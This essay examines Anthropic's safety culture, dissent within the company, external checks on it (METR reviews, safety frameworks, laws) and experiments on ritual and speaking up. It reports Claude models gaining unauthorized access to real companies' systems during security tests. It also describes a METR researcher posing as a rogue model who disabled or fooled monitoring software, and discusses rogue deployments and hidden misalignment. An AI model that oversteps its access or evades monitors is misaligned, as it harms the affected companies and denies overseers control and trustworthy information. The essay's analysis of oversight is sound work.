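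Cooling also assumes that nobody new joins. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees, and former staff and others familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Newcomers may dilute the founders' convictions faster than departures concentrate them. But this dilution would not help much if the same few people still decided on releases, or if the newcomers had no interest in questioning them.

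Yudkowsky concluded that a group should tolerate a dissenter well past the point where expulsion seems justified, because once that person is gone, someone else becomes the odd one out. A persistent critic also makes milder disagreement look reasonable. But he also saw a drawback to tolerating dissent. He cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that a science makes real progress only once its practitioners share a technical language and stop explaining themselves to outsiders. Likewise, a lab could not get much done if it reopened at every meeting the question of whether AI is dangerous.

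He argued more broadly in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007) that any group with an unusual goal, however worthy, drifts towards cultish behaviour unless it constantly works against the drift. He compared this effort to air conditioning, since a house warms up again as soon as someone switches it off. He also thought it a mistake to ask whether a group is a cult, rather than how cultish it is and where. In science, this meant asking, for example, whether journals favour famous authors and whether hiding authors' names from reviewers helps. An AI lab might ask whether it receives a safety report differently when a founder's friend writes it.

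The later history of Yudkowsky's readers suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough. In Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, several interviewees said that his essays supply the raw material for a cult, because some of the people they attract are looking for one. According to the article, Yudkowsky has little interest in running a cult and keeps people around him who disagree with him.

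### Forecasts that become premises

AI leaders have to act on forecasts before anyone can confirm them. This becomes a problem when staff forget that a working assumption began as a guess. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) tells readers to acknowledge uncertainty, and says that AI may not advance nearly as fast as he imagines and that the risks he describes may never materialize. Yet the Washington Post traced the beliefs that staff treat as obvious to his essays, memos and talks. If both accounts are accurate, staff are adopting his beliefs without his qualifications. The essay may contribute to this, since he calls the passage humanity is entering "inevitable" in its opening paragraph.

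A forecast is harder to challenge when it rests on private knowledge. While Anthropic was recruiting him, Vendrov told a co-founder in a private chat that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder told Vendrov he was wrong. He said serious people in Washington were watching closely, spoke to him regularly and trusted him. Vendrov writes that in retrospect this was the moment he decided to join. A recruit can't check a co-founder's account of private conversations. Deferring can still be sensible, because a lab's leaders do know things a recruit doesn't, but people who defer repeatedly learn to stop asking.

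Leaders' forecasts can also err towards caution. According to the profile in 凤凰网, before OpenAI began training GPT-3, an early language model, Amodei's safety team there feared that it might turn out to be an AGI, and this concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. GPT-3 was nowhere near AGI. The profile also has some evidence that Anthropic's staff are not all reverent, since some joke that Amodei has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Sam Altman's online name.

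The most public argument over such an assumption began in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited a product vision slide, several years old, that came out in litigation and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". If staff do expect to hand over control, they may be slower to object when a system takes some of it early.

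Mills supported the story with Amodei's statements. In February 2026, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will really want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested, as one possible future, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

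Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his post, in which he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern, but thinks letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug is often desirable and will save many lives. He added that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, and to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI by itself.

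The distinction fits some of his earlier remarks better than others. Handing a safety-critical task to a machine that does it better is compatible with democratic control. Letting a machine decide who gets which resources is much closer to governing, though he raised this only as a possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address those remarks.

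The Axios report is fairly weak evidence about Anthropic's culture. A consensus "among some employees" could mean a large majority or a handful of people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", and that not everyone who holds it thinks it is good. If so, many employees probably held the view before they joined, and hiring could explain the consensus without Amodei's talks.

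### Rivals' warnings and Amodei's own

Several of the people criticizing Anthropic compete with it. Alexandr Wang, who wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, leads AI at Meta, and Altman and Ball work at OpenAI. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Not all the critics are rivals, either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. A competitor's motive is a reason to check a criticism against other evidence, but it doesn't make the criticism false.

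Altman had made a related complaint in October. He posted that he was uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force or a surrender of human judgment to AI models", and called it a real safety issue. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, interpreted the post as a veiled criticism of Anthropic. Days before the post, the New York Times had reported that Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, was meeting religious leaders to discuss whether models might be conscious and how to give them morals. Olah had also considered whether models could make something like a Catholic confession.

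Altman was concerned about reverence for models, which is different from staff devotion to a mission or a chief executive, but such reverence could still affect safety judgment. An engineer who reveres a model may accept its explanation of a suspicious test result instead of investigating. But nothing in the report about Olah shows anyone doing this. Asking whether a model has experiences or consulting priests about morals does not amount to worshipping or obeying a model.

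Amodei had also warned against religious thinking nine months before Altman's post, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He urges readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He thinks some of the least sensible voices became prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction. He wants discussion of risk to be sober and factual, partly because he thinks sensational discussion provoked a backlash that left people less willing to act.

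Amodei, Altman and Yudkowsky agree that people who treat AI as a matter of faith will judge its dangers badly, but they disagree about who is doing it. Amodei was writing about alarmists, Altman's target was apparently Amodei's company, and Yudkowsky expected the problem in every group with a cause, including his own. Amodei objected that the alarmists "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Building a technology that he has warned could destroy humanity is also an extreme action, and Anthropic's evidence that it can do so safely has to meet the same standard.

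## The case that outside checks matter more than culture

An outsider cannot learn whether Anthropic's evidence meets that standard by measuring how devoted its staff are. Some researchers and critics therefore think devotion is the wrong thing to argue about. They expect a lab's behaviour to depend on how it makes money, who owns and governs it, and whether anyone independent can inspect its work. If they are right, a lab full of believers would act much like a lab full of careerists that faced the same competition and inspectors.

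Amodei accepts part of this. He spends much of his time as chief executive on culture, but he evidently does not expect outsiders to take it on trust. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of September 2026, he wrote that every frontier company should give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. He called such access "the key step for verifiability" of any promise to control the pace of AI (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

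### Sincerity, competition and self-inspection

Outsiders can see a lab's decisions but can only guess at the motives behind them. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed decisions he held against Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on speeding up its own AI research. He also cited a letter, which Anthropic later walked back, telling Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Amodei replied by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, and strict filters on biological questions. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and says Amodei pointed out that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision.

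He is right, and this is a problem for his defence as well as for his critics. Strict biological filters could come from concern for humanity or from fear of lawsuits, and they would look the same from outside. Motives still matter, since a company that acts safely only to protect its reputation will stop when it thinks nobody can see. But an outsider learns more about a company's motives by looking where it did not expect anyone to look than by listening to its staff describe their values.

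Sincere people also fear falling behind, and that fear shows in the labs' written rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors' actions. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since replaced, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's might never cross it.

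Such rules can weaken safeguards across an industry without anyone becoming less sincere. When one lab relaxes its protections, the overall danger rises, and a second lab can relax its own on the grounds that doing so adds little danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That concern is fair, and it is a reason to want rules that bind every competitor at once. Amodei's "race to the top" also depends on keeping up, and he told Calvin that it works far better if the company is at the frontier. Any safety measure that made Anthropic fall behind would therefore undermine this strategy as well as its profits.

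The argument's last claim is that people who share a culture cannot audit themselves, even with good intentions. If they share a premise about where danger lies, they will look for danger there, and anyone they choose to check their work will probably share that premise. An internal checker also reports to people who want the project to succeed and has to keep working with them.

Two episodes at Anthropic in 2026 support this. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters had been off for those chats for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report and downgraded a verdict from February. Few companies talk more about biological weapons, and Amodei cites the filters as proof of costly commitment, yet that concern did not lead anyone to close the gap for most of a year.

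The other episode began on July 30, when Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's own staff found the missing transcripts in August, but they did so while gathering material for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

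Anthropic published both failures itself, which many companies would not have done, so insiders can find their own errors. But someone reading either disclosure cannot tell how many similar gaps remain.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Outsiders can inspect some of a lab's commitments because they are in writing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve did. In December 2025 Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored these documents from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance scores cover who makes decisions, who can challenge them, how the company audits itself and what it does about its culture.

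| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The benchmark is demanding, and no company scores above 50% in any of the four main areas. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Companies selling similar products under similar pressure have promised very different things, so competition leaves their leaders some room to choose. This counts against the strongest version of the case for outside checks.

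To assess culture, the researchers looked for leaders who set the tone by committing themselves to managing risk, practices that make staff aware of risk in their daily work, and safe ways to speak up. They call the second criterion "risk culture", and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it. Nvidia, a chipmaker with no reputation for ideological zeal, came first with 75%. Its framework describes regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic scored 50% for its compulsory training in information security. xAI also scored 50%, partly for saying that it might survey its employees. Amodei's fortnightly talks could not count towards Anthropic's score because the researchers scored only what the frameworks contain.

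Anthropic did much better on letting staff speak up, scoring 90%, the same as G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. In its framework, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, a route to the board if the complaint was about that executive, and protection from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticizing an employer, in ways that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI scored 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but made no promise against retaliation.

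These scores are for documents and reveal little about behaviour. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the report that normally contains them. A company that treats its critics well but writes little down would score badly. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a company that does more than it promises from one that does less.

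The frameworks leave the most important decisions with executives. OpenAI's leaders are responsible for accepting whatever risk remains, and at Anthropic the chief executive and the policy's responsible officer "make the ultimate determination". Both companies have bodies that could restrain these executives. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to keep the company to its mission, receives the safety reports before deployment. Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that staff had filed every report on time without judging whether the model was dangerous.

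All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion that bears directly on inspection. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### METR's inspections

METR has come closest to the kind of inspection that Amodei called for. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught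 the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The exercise exposed weaknesses in the monitoring that a survey of employees' values could not have revealed.

In October, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. The argument combines several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the company's tests are unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from much of the misalignment that remained. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were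 limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

Anthropic and METR agreed on the conclusion but disagreed about the reasons. Reassurance based on what models cannot do will weaken as the models improve, while reassurance based on sound monitoring could last longer. A company whose staff trusted its safeguards might not notice whether it was relying on the models' limits or on its monitoring.

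The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. METR doesn't habitually criticize Anthropic. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had found the evidence in an earlier report "generally clearly represented".

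Anthropic has since widened METR's access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it would give six METR staff almost the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. The first results appeared on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set.

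However, evaluators who are free to publish their conclusions may not be free to publish the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, a reasonable concern that outsiders cannot check. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe where the important redactions fell. The public therefore has to trust METR about much of what it previously had to trust Anthropic about, and the question about sincerity applies to the inspectors as well.

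Gyges thinks METR fails that test because it has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. He was writing a month before METR's new access began. That access lets METR examine more, but it still depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't refuse supervision.

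Evidence from another industry suggests that such dependence matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. METR relies on donors, so payment isn't the main concern, but it needs the labs' permission to enter and so has a reason to avoid offending them if it wants to return.

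### What the law requires

Laws could give inspectors and employees rights that a company cannot take back. The main laws so far are in California, Illinois and the European Union, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and pass the reports to officers and directors every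 quarter.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour before release would probably qualify, but a colleague in product design who noticed the same behaviour might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other workers who report a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if nobody has broken the law. SB 53 also protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act on them, not reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

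The act also requires companies to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, though what would count as a violation is still unclear. The possibility of fines gives a company a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which SaferAI judged less comprehensive than the company's main policy. Calvin complained that it contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

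Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's new law as the first to do so ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI," July 2026). That is a long wait in an industry that changes quickly. The audits' value will depend on whether auditors may judge the danger itself or only whether the company followed its own procedures.

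Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, undertake to promote "a healthy risk culture". Signing gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code gives examples of what would indicate such a culture: staff can challenge decisions about risk, those who assess risk have enough independence, and the company does not retaliate against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Another indicator is an anonymous survey in which staff report that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. A regulator who asked for several years of such surveys would learn more about a lab's culture than any reporter has learned from a chant or a nickname, provided that employees believed the surveys were anonymous.

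### What inspectors need from insiders

Safety researchers object to relying on inspection alone because inspection can turn into a ritual. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses the word for audits and paperwork that organizations carry out without asking whether they make anyone safer. Staff learn to perform risk management as an end in itself, and a company can satisfy every inspector without reducing the danger. A lab that mocks ceremonies such as burning an effigy could still fill in forms that do just as little to prevent an accident.

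Boeing's 737 MAX had a government regulator with far more legal power than METR. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. Some of the people best placed to give a warning were Boeing employees who did certification work for the regulator. A US House committee later published results from a 2016 internal survey of these employees, in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

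An inspector sees the documents that insiders wrote, the logs they kept and the tests they chose to run. METR's six evaluators at Anthropic work among thousands of employees and have to decide where to look. An engineer who tells them that one result never made sense may save them months, or point them to something they might never have found. Outside visitors to monasteries depend on the monks similarly. But insiders also need inspectors, because an employee who has failed to persuade her manager needs someone else to tell, preferably someone whose salary does not depend on the launch.

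*Unsafe at any AUC* recommends giving safety staff senior posts and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who are critical almost to a fault. A lab that screens applicants for commitment to its mission may struggle to hire such people, and struggle even more to promote them, although they are the employees an inspector would most want to talk to.

METR could measure how much culture adds by recording whether it learned of each serious problem from its own tests, from documents the company handed over, or from employees who volunteered the information. If employees volunteer little, even at labs that praise candour, then METR is finding most problems through its access and authority. If employees provide the best leads, a lab whose staff are afraid to talk could pass an inspection it should fail.

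## Whether ritual quietens dissent: the experiments

Inspectors and managers rely on people to volunteer what they know. Psychologists can measure how often people do this by giving one member of a group information that the others lack and recording whether that person shares it. They can also test whether a ritual makes sharing less likely by varying what the group does beforehand.

Most of these experiments study synchrony, moving or making sounds in time with other people, as in marching or singing together. Experimenters can change the timing while keeping the rest of the activity much the same. But studying synchrony alone leaves out much of what gives a ritual its force, such as its history and its meaning to the participants.

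### Six minutes of chanting

Gelfand, Caluori and colleagues (2020), in *The cultural evolutionary trade-off of ritualistic synchrony*, tested dissent directly. They divided 278 people into 80 groups of three or four. In some groups, all members chanted the same one-syllable words for six minutes. In the others, each member chanted different words from the rest. Every group then had to choose a company in an exercise. The researchers had given one randomly chosen member more complete information than the others, so this person had reason to favour a different choice.

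| What the informed member did | Same words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared the extra information | 44.7% | 78.6% |
| Argued at least once for their own choice | 78.9% | 100% |
| Repeated the argument (average number of times) | 2.21 | 3.36 |

The first row corresponds to 17 of 38 synchronized groups and 33 of 42 controls. If the type of chanting made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about once in 500 such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, because with only 80 groups the counts are compatible with a true gap from about 14 to 54 percentage points.

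The first two rows also show that people can disagree without giving their reasons. In the synchronized groups, 30 informed members argued for their own choice, but at least 13 of them never shared the information behind it. The equivalent in an AI lab would be an engineer who says she is uneasy about a launch but doesn't mention the test result that worried her, which makes it easy for her colleagues to outvote her.

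All three measures describe the informed member's behaviour, not the quality of the group's decision. Members of the control groups had also just spent six minutes saying something different from everyone around them, which may be good practice for disagreeing. The experiment had no group that did no chanting, which is the comparison a company would want, so the result could come from unison discouraging dissent, the control task encouraging it, or both.

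In a separate study of creativity, Gelfand and colleagues had 149 people in 42 groups walk around campus for seven or eight minutes, either in step with the experimenter or at their own pace. Each group then wrote a story together. Two raters who did not know which groups had walked in step judged those groups' stories less creative, though no shorter or simpler. The difference in creativity was only just statistically significant.

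It also fits poorly with an earlier experiment. Mogan, Bulbulia and Fischer (2019), in *Joint Action Enhances Cohesion and Positive Affect, but Suppresses Aspects of Creativity*, had 138 students march on the spot in time, march out of time or watch a video of others marching. Synchrony made no detectable difference to how many uses students thought of for a newspaper or a paperclip, or to how original their ideas were. Students who had worked together on their marching did somewhat worse at word puzzles with a single correct answer, but this happened whether they were trying to march in time or out of time. The evidence that synchrony harms creativity is therefore weaker than the evidence that it discourages people from speaking up.

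### Three people with the same warning

Having several people check each decision might only partly make up for quieter employees. Suppose three members of a release committee each know that a model failed a safety test, and each is as likely to mention it as Gelfand's informed members were to share their information. If they act independently, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.553³, or about 17%, in a synchronized group and 0.214³, or about 1%, in a control group.

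The three people probably don't decide independently, though, because they sit in the same meeting and feel the same pressures. If a launch date or an enthusiastic chief executive keeps one of them quiet, it probably affects the other two. In the extreme case, where all three speak or none does, three people are no better than one, and the warning is raised only 45% of the time in the synchronized group and 79% in the control. Someone who speaks first may encourage the others, but that doesn't help if nobody goes first. Each person's chance of speaking could also change, since people who know that two colleagues share their worry may feel braver, or may each wait for someone else to raise it.

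An outsider could help more than another insider. If two insiders always speak or stay silent together, and a third person who did not join the ritual speaks independently at the control rate, the chance that someone raises the warning is about 88%. That is higher than for three synchronized insiders, even on the generous assumption that they speak independently. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the number of reviewers can be a misleading measure of safety when all of them have been through the same ceremonies.

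### Cooperation, obedience and divided roles

Synchrony also seems to have benefits, and psychologists studied those first. In *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009), Wiltermuth and Heath had 30 people walk around a campus in groups of three, either in step or normally. They then played a game in which each person chose a number from 1 to 7 without consulting the others, and everyone's payment depended heavily on the lowest number chosen. In the first round, people who had walked in step chose 5.4 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who had walked normally. They also said they trusted their partners more. The difference in choices was not significant in later rounds.

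In another of their experiments, 105 people listened to "O Canada" through headphones. Some sang, and some also moved plastic cups, in or out of time with their group. They then chose how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a shared fund, which benefited the group at the giver's expense. Those who had acted in time gave more in most rounds, and their giving did not decline as it did among those who had acted out of time. They felt more like a team but no happier, so the effect did not depend on a better mood.

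These findings bear on the last of the four steps in safety judgment, changing course. If a lab decides to pause a dangerous line of work, one team that carries on can defeat the purpose, so the lab depends on its least cooperative team, much as the players in the number game depend on their least cooperative member. If synchrony makes people more willing to make personal sacrifices for the group, it could make a pause easier to carry out.

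The same readiness can lead people to follow bad instructions. Gelfand and colleagues cite later experiments by Scott Wiltermuth in which people who had acted in synchrony complied more often with a request to blast a stranger with noise, and with an experimenter's order to grind up live pill bugs. In the noise study, according to Scientific American's *Acting in Unison Stirs Up Aggression*, teams chose what another team would have to listen to, and those that had moved their cups in time more often chose a loud burst of static. Gelfand and colleagues conclude that synchrony may help a group that needs to agree quickly but harm one that needs disagreement to decide well. An AI lab needs people to disagree before it decides on a release, and often needs the same people to cooperate afterwards.

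Cooperation is also different from dividing up a difficult job. Connor Wood, Catherine Caldwell-Harris and Anna Stopa tested this in a 2018 experiment, summarized in *Rhythm, Synchrony and Complex Social Coordination* by CMAC, the research centre where Wood and Caldwell-Harris did the work. Groups of three swung pendulums to a single metronome or to three different ones. Each group then wrote sentences using at least one word from every member's separate list, which required negotiating and taking turns. The synchronized groups did worse and, by several measures, reported more conflict and less liking for one another. Wood and Caldwell-Harris suggest that synchrony weakens people's sense of being separate, which makes it harder for them to play different roles. However, the unsynchronized groups also wore headphones and faced away from each other, so the difference may not be due to rhythm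 alone.

A safety review looks more like Wood's sentence task than the number game. One person runs the tests, another looks for faults in them, and a third decides, and the review fails if they all start doing the same job.

Synchrony can also arise spontaneously, and then it may be a good sign. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, monitored the heartbeats of 44 groups choosing between three candidates for a university job. The researchers had divided the facts among the members so that a group would probably choose wrongly unless it pooled them. Twenty-three groups chose correctly. A model that used only the synchrony between members' heart rates during the discussion distinguished the successful groups from the others about 73% of the time. Heart rates may synchronise because members are listening closely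 to one another. The finding is a correlation and concerns people absorbed in an argument, so it doesn't contradict Gelfand's result, but it suggests that members of a close group can still share awkward facts.

### Expectations and failed replications

Experimenters in this field have usually known which groups they had synchronized, and may have treated those groups more warmly without meaning to. Rennung and Göritz, in *Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (2016), combined 60 experiments and found a medium-sized effect of synchrony on helpful and cooperative behaviour. They could not distinguish this effect from zero in the nine behavioural experiments whose experimenters did not know which groups were synchronized. They still found an effect on attitudes, such as liking and feeling close, when experimenters did not know this.

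Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, argue that participants' expectations are a problem too. They described Wiltermuth and Heath's campus walk to 216 people, who did no walking themselves, and asked how the walkers would feel. The answers closely matched the original results, including the lack of any difference in happiness. Atwood and colleagues also report two attempts to repeat another of Wiltermuth and Heath's experiments with experimenters who did not know the condition. Synchrony did not increase cooperation, trust or conformity in either.

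*The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect* (Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues, 2023) offers a reasonable defence of the synchrony effect. It cites a virtual-reality experiment in which neither participants nor experimenters knew the condition. Participants still felt closer to computer-generated partners who moved in time with them, though other measures showed no effect. The paper also cites work with infants, who are unlikely to have guessed what the experimenters expected. Newer evidence from children is mixed. A registered test with 75 children, *Motor synchrony, social learning and closeness in group play settings* (2025), found moderate evidence that synchrony made no difference to whom the children liked or imitated. *Beyond unison* (Romero-Naranjo, 2026) reviews the dispute without taking a side and calls the standard effect modest and sensitive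 to experimental design.

This bears on the chanting study because Gelfand and colleagues do not report in the main text whether the people running it knew which groups were chanting in unison. Participants may also have guessed that an experimenter who had them chant together wanted them to agree. That would spoil the result for a psychologist interested in the effects of rhythm, but it matters less for a company. An employee who infers from a chant that her leaders want unity may withhold a warning, and the company loses it just as it would if the rhythm had kept her quiet.

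The failed replications weaken the case for Gelfand's finding but don't refute it, because they tested cooperation, trust and conformity rather than whether an informed member shares a fact. A team including Zwaan, Nosek and Errington retested 274 positive claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, and 55% replicated. The chanting result is statistically stronger than many, so it probably has a somewhat better than even chance of being right about the direction of the effect. The true effect is likely smaller than 34 points.

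### A private ritual and the response to error

The chanting study concerned speaking up, but a ritual could also affect whether people notice a problem at all. *Rituals decrease the neural response to performance failure* (Hobson, Bonk and Inzlicht, 2017) examined how the brain responds to a person's own mistakes, using data from 48 students. For a week, 22 of them practised a fixed sequence of gestures at home, such as making fists, raising their arms and taking slow breaths. The other 26 spent the same time touching moving blocks on a screen. The researchers never used the word "ritual" with the students.

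The students then came to the laboratory and pressed one key when they saw the letter M and another when they saw W. M appeared four times as often, which made it easy to press the wrong key for W. Halfway through, each student repeated the gestures or the block-touching. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the error-related negativity, a brief electrical signal that appears 50 to 100 milliseconds after a mistake. A more negative voltage means a stronger response. Many researchers think the signal reflects both the detection of an error and some distress about it.

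After the ritual, the average signal shrank from −4.87 to −1.22 microvolts. In the control group it barely changed, from −2.26 to −2.23. The ritual had no detectable effect on how fast or how accurately the students responded, and they did not report feeling calmer.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that ritual makes people careless about mistakes. The ritual group happened to start with a larger average response, so some of the drop may be a return to normal, and the two groups did not differ significantly afterwards. Hobson and colleagues acknowledge that slow breathing may have relaxed the students, and that a more energetic ritual could have the opposite effect. A weaker reaction might also be useful if it makes an engineer more willing to admit her own error, or harmful if it makes her feel less need to fix it, but the experiment tested neither possibility. Pressing the wrong key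 is also very different from missing a sign that a model is deceiving its testers, which may take weeks to recognize and may not be anyone's mistake.

### From strangers to colleagues

Some researchers have studied synchrony outside the laboratory. For *Synchrony and Physiological Arousal Increase Cohesion and Cooperation in Large Naturalistic Groups* (2018), Jackson, Jong and colleagues had large groups of strangers march in a sports stadium, then filmed from the roof how they gathered and cooperated. Gelfand and colleagues also describe a study of nine real rituals in New Zealand, in which those involving synchrony did the most to encourage choices that benefited the group. Both studies measured cooperation rather than dissent. *The effectiveness of group interpersonal synchrony in young autistic adults’ work environment* (2024) sets out a plan for a randomized trial in workplaces, but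 it contains no results and concerns only young autistic adults.

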